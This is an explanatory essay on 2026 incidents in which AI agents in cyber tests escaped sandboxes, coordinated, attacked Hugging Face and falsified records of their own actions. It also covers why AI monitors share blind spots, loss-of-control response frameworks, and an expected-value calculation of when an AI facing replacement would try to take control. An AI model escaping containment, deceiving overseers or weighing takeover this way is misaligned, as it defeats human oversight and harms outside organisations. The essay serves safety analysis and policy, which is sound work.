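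All the tests measured hacking ability. A typical task asks the model to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to find out what the model can do without them. The test environment then has to prevent the harm that the filters normally would.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

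OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes without direct internet access, and each agent was supposed to work alone. But all the agents could install software from one shared service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet. Network controls blocked other outgoing traffic, and general security software monitored the company's systems.

OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes how these layers failed. By July 8, agents were using the shared service to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other. On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its own sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. Network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the shared service instead. The agents' separation from each other and from the internet both depended on that service, much as two laboratories at Pirbright depended on the same drains.

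METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They could already obtain the flags by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their method, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

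| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
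| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data.

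Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems. Many agents' runs had also ended at the start of July 12, and METR could not determine why. OpenAI's shutdown began a week later, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had managed to disable that tool, one break-in would have defeated both containment and detection.

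Shutting down the research model took longer still. On July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of models. On July 29, they found and shut down one more version, which they had missed even though the company had full authority over its own machines.

This probably was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI regained control within days and with bearable losses. It was still closer to one than a chatbot's misbehavior is, because for more than a week nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

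### Warnings that came first

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. During training, agents began leaving messages on the shared service on May 12 and had used it to reach the internet by May 26. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On June 27, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the shared service to communicate. The on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic took the service down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they had found, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.

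The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Salem's staff had made a similar mistake when they restarted their reactor after the first breaker failure. About two days after the rebuild, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

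These tests had no monitoring layer because OpenAI had concentrated its AI monitors on the work it considered riskiest. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and already covered many training runs and most internal coding.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but perhaps optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they let the test continue after the one on June 27.

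### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all cyber tests the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

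In each of these cases, a misconfiguration had left Claude's internet connection open, so it did not have to get past a barrier. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environment knew that the connection was open.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but carried on in all four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran before the public registry's security checks removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a company's application, realized that the target was real, and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

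In August, Anthropic staff assembling records for METR came across a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first review had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also revised its account of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its developers intend. Its later analysis found that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to strengthen that evidence, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

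All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, which Anthropic's July report identified as Irregular, one of several outside firms that create security tests for Anthropic. The report attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The incidents are therefore not four independent measurements of how often containment fails.

OpenAI and AISI ran their tests on their own infrastructure, so the evidence that Irregular was a common cause is limited to Anthropic. The risk is broader, because a contractor that builds tests for several laboratories could leave the same connection open at all of them, and each laboratory might assume that the contractor had checked it.

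### The UK test

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. No agent escaped the sandbox, and AISI found none that tried. The 8% therefore reflects how agents used access they already had and cannot be used as a failure rate for containment.

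It also averages over seven very different models:

Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%

the other five models: 0 of 44 runs

Even these rates are uncertain, because the runs affected each other. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

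In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases stopping the agent depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Emergency disconnection can evidently be fast when the operator knows where the agents are and wants to stop them. But detection took three days. AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran.

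### Sorting the failures

| | Misconfiguration | Missing layer | Defeated layer | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Impossible tasks | Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Sandbox and network isolation | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| Anthropic | Internet left open | Real-time monitoring | None | Up to about seven months |
| AISI | Some tasks that looked unsolvable | Real-time monitoring, and limits on internet use | None | 3 days |

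Only OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier meant to hold them. Anthropic's connection was already open, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access. All three lacked a monitor that could recognize what the agents were doing and stop them in time. Checking the connections before each test and watching the test live would probably have prevented most of the harm, and both are easier than building a flawless sandbox.

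The three organizations also all assumed that tests were safer than real use, partly because everything inside a test was supposed to be fictional. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own systems, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, which relied largely on one layer of defense. So the tests in which models were told to hack had neither the filters nor the live monitors.

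### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Nobody can read the output of thousands of agents as they work, so the laboratories increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models. This helps less if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. The filters that ship with one of its public models would have blocked all three, and a classifier from its coding products would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, though a separate system, accepted the same faulty reasoning.

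A monitor's input may matter as much as its underlying model. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A copy that sees only the actions might therefore be a better check than a different model that also reads the justifications. However, it would miss the intentions that agents often state openly in their reasoning.

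METR faced a related problem in its investigation, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. It found 96 transcripts this way, about 7%, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The model missed others, including falsifications by the agent that had started the message board. METR mostly blames the complexity of the material, so the misses don't prove that the model shared a blind spot with the agents. But METR could hardly rule that out while relying on one of the models under investigation.

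Using another company's model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, and also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. Answering benchmark questions differs from spotting an attack, so the 60% figure is a reason for caution, not an estimate of how often two monitors would both miss an attack.

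Alignment methods can share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven ways they could fail, to see how much the methods' failures overlap.

Anthropic has experimental evidence of one such shared cause, a training defect that weakened several kinds of restraint at once. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader and try to get around safety monitoring. The same model without this training misbehaved less.

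A training error can also make a monitor less effective. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. If that happened, the model would become less trustworthy, and a monitor that relies on its reasoning would also become less useful.

The large number of agents did not bring much diversity either. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% joined the attack. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, but far too few to stop the rest.

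### Why averages mislead against a searching adversary

Unlike the causes behind a beta factor, an adversary can keep trying. Suppose that a sandbox stops 99.99% of the different things an agent might attempt. One attempt at random succeeds once in 10,000 times, which sounds safe. But if 1,200 agents each try 100 different things, the expected number of successes is:

1,200 × 100 × 0.0001 = 12

An agent that exploits a flaw once can usually do it again, and it can post the flaw for other agents to use. The failure rate then jumps from 0.01% to nearly 100% until somebody fixes the flaw.

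Extra layers also help less than multiplication suggests. Suppose that each of two layers lets through one attempt in 1,000. A random fault would have to pass both at the same moment, but an adversary can get through the first, keep its position, and then start on the second. The average number of attempts it needs is:

both layers at the same moment: 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

one layer after the other: 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000

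If defenders notice each time the adversary gets through the first layer, and throw it out after one try at the second, it again needs about a million attempts. Without this detection, the second layer mainly adds some time to the attack.

When OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the service in early July, it removed the agents but did not undo the research model's training. The model had been training while agents were already using the message board and the internet connection, and OpenAI believes this reinforced the habit of using them.

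Averages can also hide the conditions that produce trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, which was called ExploitGym. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was far more likely to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

If OpenAI had checked its sandbox using only solvable tasks, it might have found almost nothing wrong. Anthropic's first count is similarly misleading. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single test, and another run of that test would have been much more likely to be harmful.

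### What the laboratories changed, and who has checked

OpenAI removed the shared software service from its research sandboxes and paused some training of its latest models while it made changes. It now requires stronger isolation for high-risk work, with two separate layers of network controls. It also requires chain-of-thought monitors to cover all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

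OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough, though it may not be for later models. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

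Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape or probe its environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside firms that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each test, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the agent throughout. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may be false. AISI is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring.

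Most of these changes are to software. Engineers have also published designs for isolation hardware with physical disconnects.

The laboratories ran most of the published tests of the changes themselves. OpenAI tested its monitors on records of the July attack, and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, though models had exploited various misconfigurations. It also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behavior on the real internet could be better or worse.

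METR and Redwood could not settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing whether its safeguards and planned fixes were effective. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight-week investigation of the company's four incidents.

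An outside team could test the new barriers by instructing a capable model to escape, then timing how long the staff on call take to stop it. The team would run the test inside a second sealed environment and give the staff no warning. This would be a better test than investigating past incidents, because even a thorough investigation would not show whether the new barriers hold.

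## Preparing society and infrastructure for a loss of control

If an AI gets past its barriers and spreads beyond the company that runs it, officials will have to decide quickly what to switch off and whether society can bear the shutdown. Gruetzemacher published his framework in May 2026 so that people could work out much of this in advance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments lacked a common way to analyze such incidents, and that there was no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had sorted incidents by degree, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into categories, but he assigns an action to each one.

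The response begins with Containment, in the broad sense that includes emergency disconnection. People cut the AI off from what it needs to keep operating: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity, listed roughly in order of how much harm their loss would do to everyone else. They then remove the AI, a stage called Threat Neutralization, which should be complete before anyone restores service.

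### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher bases the response on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accident, AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow and use up the supply. For such cases, he recommends circuit breakers, which are easily reset automatic cutoffs that disconnect the systems from each other at a preset threshold.

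Circuit breakers halt stock trading when prices fall too fast and disconnect power grid equipment when the frequency drifts. If a breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the systems should disconnect, just as a reactor's control rods drop when their magnets lose current. Afterwards the systems would restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers checked them.

An adversarial AI could learn the threshold and stay just below it, or behave well until the breaker reset. For these cases Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, using a structure he borrows from nuclear strategy. Officials authorize increasingly severe measures one at a time and keep each in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government, which guards against rash decisions but takes time.

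Real incidents may fit more than one category. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which resembles an accident, but they also evaded controls, and some falsified records. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap but does not explain how to tell them apart during an incident.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher grades measures by how much critical infrastructure they restrict.

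| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI programs that counter the rogue AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, coordination between countries |
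| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and production |

Class 0 covers anything up to the shutdown of a single data center. He expects a large jump after that, because an AI that has spread to a second site has probably spread to many. Two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he described a somewhat similar Class 0 incident, in which an agent in one data center spreads malware until people detect it and shut it down.

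Automatic breakers are poorly suited to Class 2 because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher makes an exception for a crisis that has left people unable to order the shutdown themselves, and would set the threshold extremely high. This is still risky because an AI or a hostile state could try to trigger the breaker.

His rule for moving up a class is that the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage the measure would do. Read literally, this would have officials wait for the damage to happen. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a measure with the harm it would probably prevent:

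expected harm prevented = reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the disaster

### One incident, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a cloud company notices that its maintenance agent is copying itself to servers it has no reason to use. Staff isolate those servers and shut the data center down for a day, at a cost of $5 million. These steps are Class 0, and the company can take them alone.

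On Wednesday, three other cloud companies find copies. Gruetzemacher calls this stage the self-exfiltration window, when the AI has escaped its operator but still depends on computers that people can identify. Governments consider a Class 1 response that would close whole cloud regions at a cost of $3 billion a day. Their advisers put the chance of a $200 billion disaster at 15%, and think a shutdown would lower it to 5%:

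0.10 × $200 billion = $20 billion

A five-day shutdown would cost $15 billion and pass the test, but a ten-day shutdown would cost $30 billion and fail. Whether a shutdown passes therefore depends on how fast engineers can find and remove the copies, and nobody would know that on Wednesday.

Two weeks later, the AI is in the control systems of power companies and factories in several countries, and it reinfects machines that engineers have cleaned. What remains is Class 2, the shutdown of power and production across whole countries, perhaps even by a nuclear pulse if officials could not reach the people who run the grid. If the shutdown would kill a million people, then by expected deaths alone it would pass the test if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than:

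1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI with that much precision, so officials who followed the proportionality rule might shut off the power on almost any serious suspicion. Gruetzemacher guards against this by also requiring extremely high confidence that the incident is real, and approval at the highest political level. But he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. The confidence requirement could therefore block a shutdown that the proportionality rule favors, in the hours when the decision matters most.

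Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI on some machines. Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to keep the networks disconnected and replace the equipment. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage were already close to existential.

### What officials did in a simulated crisis

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises give some idea of how people might make such decisions. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

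The scenario opened with cyberattacks on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the organizers revealed that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attacks. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

In the first half, participants could not establish who had attacked, and nearly everything else depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Preparing to fight China would make that help very hard to get.

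Participants also could not tell whether more attacks were coming, which systems were vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. They did not know how much harm their emergency measures would do, an estimate that Gruetzemacher's rule requires. Even after they learned that an AI was responsible, they did not know its goals, because it did not communicate.

While the attacker was unknown, participants favored measures that would make sense whatever the attacker turned out to be. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack and to cooperate with other countries, including China. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center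 to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how best to attack.

Two groups also discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Four runs with invited participants are weak evidence of what a real government would do. The organizers also told participants who was responsible, which was the hardest question. In a real crisis, finding this out might take much longer than a week, and the first answer might be wrong. The exercises are better evidence of how much preparation is missing. Many participants thought that by the second half an effective response might be nearly impossible, and wanted plans and backup systems in place beforehand.

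### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher uses the term "resilience" for preparing society and infrastructure for a loss of control. One of its aims is to let people reverse a loss of control that would otherwise be permanent, even though it would still do extreme harm. Experts would list the conditions people need to regain control, and engineers would build equipment that guarantees those conditions.

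In his first example, robots would need regular cryptographic authorization from infrastructure that people control. Each robot's hardware would check for a valid code and stop the robot without one, and no software could override the check. In his second, large power plants and grids would keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that nobody could block over a network, and restarting them would require two people with physical credentials.

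If the robot rule made each authorization last a day, a captured robot would stop within a day of losing contact with the people who controlled it, but so would every hospital or delivery robot in a region where a storm had cut the network. Longer authorizations would reduce that problem but give a rogue AI more time to use the robots it had captured.

Gruetzemacher would also regulate technologies that an AI could use to attack people, such as equipment for engineering pathogens. This could be useful against human terrorists too, but he expects it to be politically harder.

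### Making drastic measures survivable

Resilience is also meant to make a shutdown less harmful, and so easier to authorize. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their work. He also lists medicine and electricity, and notes that losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold places in winter.

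The amount of food is not the main obstacle. At 0.6 kilograms of dry food per person per day, feeding 340 million Americans for two weeks would take:

340 million × 0.6 kg × 14 days ≈ 2.9 million metric tons

That is less than 1% of a typical US corn harvest. Distribution would be much harder, because trucks, warehouses and payments depend on the networks that officials would have cut. Storing food locally would reduce that problem.

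Gruetzemacher's list leaves out communications. Participants in one of the RAND exercises noticed the need for them, because a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone network officials would use to contact companies and allies. Officials would have the same problem if they shut down the internet themselves. Hardened radios and separate lines would help in both cases, and be essential if anyone used a nuclear pulse. All four groups also wanted backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care.

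These preparations are also useful in a war, a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Their main danger is that a government able to survive a shutdown may order one too readily, by mistake or, as in Iran, during protests.

### The argument from physical limits

Gruetzemacher's hope of keeping control recoverable rests on two RAND papers from 2025, one by Geist and Moon and the other by Vermeer and Heitzenrater. However intelligent an AI is, it can't do what is physically or mathematically impossible. The argument has four steps:

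1. Physics and mathematics limit what anyone can do.
2. Greater intelligence does not remove these limits.
3. Engineers can protect critical systems in ways that an attacker could defeat directly only by exceeding a limit.
4. An AI would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading people, which might fail or give it away.

If all four hold, people keep a chance of regaining control even from a superintelligent AI.

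In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe two people, Alice and Bob, whose message an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Once AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As its abilities grow, they add shielding and then encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They use a one-time pad against an AI that has invented new physics.

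A one-time pad is a secret, random key as long as the message. Each letter of the key shifts one letter of the message along the alphabet. Someone who intercepts six letters without the key cannot tell whether they mean ATTACK or DEFEND, because the keys that would produce each word are equally likely. Greater intelligence would not help, because the intercepted letters contain no information about the message except its length.

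Other limits are less certain. Ordinary encryption relies on problems that seem to take too long to solve, but mathematicians have not ruled out a shortcut. Limits on prediction may also matter less than they appear to. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until no intelligence can predict it. An objection on the LessWrong page *You can't predict a game of pinball* is that whoever can control an outcome has less need to forecast it. For example, an AI that could not predict what an operator would do next month could keep talking to the operator until then to influence the decision.

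### Where real systems fall short

The third step is the hardest, because a limit protects a system only if people build and use it correctly. One-time pads are secure only if nobody reuses a key. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union printed some pad pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of its secret traffic. The Stuxnet program reached computers at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to the RAND paper objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards the paper recommends.

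Persuasion can also bypass a sound barrier. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would make this harder by requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three operators, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But a convincing forged order might fool all three for the same reason. If the first operator's agreement raises the chance for each of the others to 50%, the result is:

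0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

An AI that tried this at 100 separate sites would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 10% if the operators decided independently. But nearly all its attempts would fail, and a single suspicious operator could expose the whole campaign, a risk that Vermeer and Heitzenrater count on.

Barriers do much less against an AI that already has legitimate access. If a company used AI to decide which robots to authorize, that AI could authorize any robot. Gruetzemacher also describes "slow capture", in which society depends more on AI each year and loses the skills and institutions it would need to manage without it. People might then be afraid to use a physical switch at a power plant, even though it would still work.

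The Effective Altruism Forum reply adds that hardening could take years, which would be too long if AI improved quickly. An attacker could turn many things into weapons, from water supplies to self-driving cars, and a superintelligent AI might invent a weapon that nobody had prepared for. The reply still calls hardening worth trying, mainly because it could work against harmful AI from any source. For example, a criminal could download a model and remove the training that makes it behave well, but a well-protected power station could still resist an attack by that copy.

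That is a good reason to harden infrastructure, but not to rely on hardening. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their conclusion as a hypothesis. They expect layers of protection to slow an AI down and make it easier to catch, but do not claim that perfect defense is possible. Gruetzemacher goes further and assumes in his examples that systems that are secure now would also withstand a superintelligent AI. That looks doubtful after the summer of 2026, when agents far short of superintelligence escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes.

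### Does a proof rule out containment?

There also seems to be a mathematical argument on the other side. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies a result from computer science to AI. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The proof about AI starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists, one that can determine whether running any program on any input would harm people. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first in isolation and then, if the first stops, does something harmful. The second program harms people exactly when the first one stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

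Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent AI could run any program, and conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in this sense. Leaving a computer switched off prevents harm but doesn't meet their definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. The proof therefore doesn't show that an AI must be able to escape from a sealed room or survive a power cut.

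The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, so no checker could be perfect for laptops. In a preprint of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that people safely use smartphones without such a guarantee, but doubted that superintelligence would be as safe in practice.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied soon after the final version appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains that the theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers need to understand only the programs they build. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Developers might also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

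Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that methods for proving software correct work only on very restricted programs, and that an AI for solving society's hardest problems could not be so restricted. CSER agrees that complex AI may be hard to predict in practice. This practical difficulty is more troubling than the theorem, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way an engineer reads code.

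The published paper is also more cautious than the preprint. It claims that *total* containment is impossible, and adds that an approximate checker could at best have a very small error rate, never zero. The Max Planck Society's press release about the paper has a much broader title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Even a small error rate matters if an AI can search for the errors. But opening a breaker by hand does not require predicting what a program will do.

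### Would preparation deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could discourage an AI from trying to take control, because success would be less likely and planning would be harder. If the AI would gain nothing from a failed attempt, it should try only if:

chance of success × value of success > value of continuing to cooperate

Suppose an AI values successfully taking control at 100 and cooperating at 10. If preparations lower its chance of success from 30% to 5%, the expected value of an attempt falls from 30 to 5, and the AI should keep cooperating. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to gain from cooperating. If it values cooperating at only 1, it should try even with a 5% chance. Developers routinely replace their models, and Gruetzemacher recognizes that systems facing replacement may take significant risks.

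The threat also has to be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, argues that countries cannot believably deter rivals by threatening their AI projects, because neither side could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that threatened to cut its own power grid could at least do it, and good food reserves would make the threat more convincing. Frelinger and Mueller also hope that resilience will deter conflict, but they are writing about governments, which have long experience of judging each other's threats.

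AI systems may not judge threats in the same way. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. An AI that believes its surroundings are simulated has no reason to fear a real shutdown. One that takes the threat seriously might postpone any open attempt to take control and spend years making itself indispensable, which would look like good behavior.
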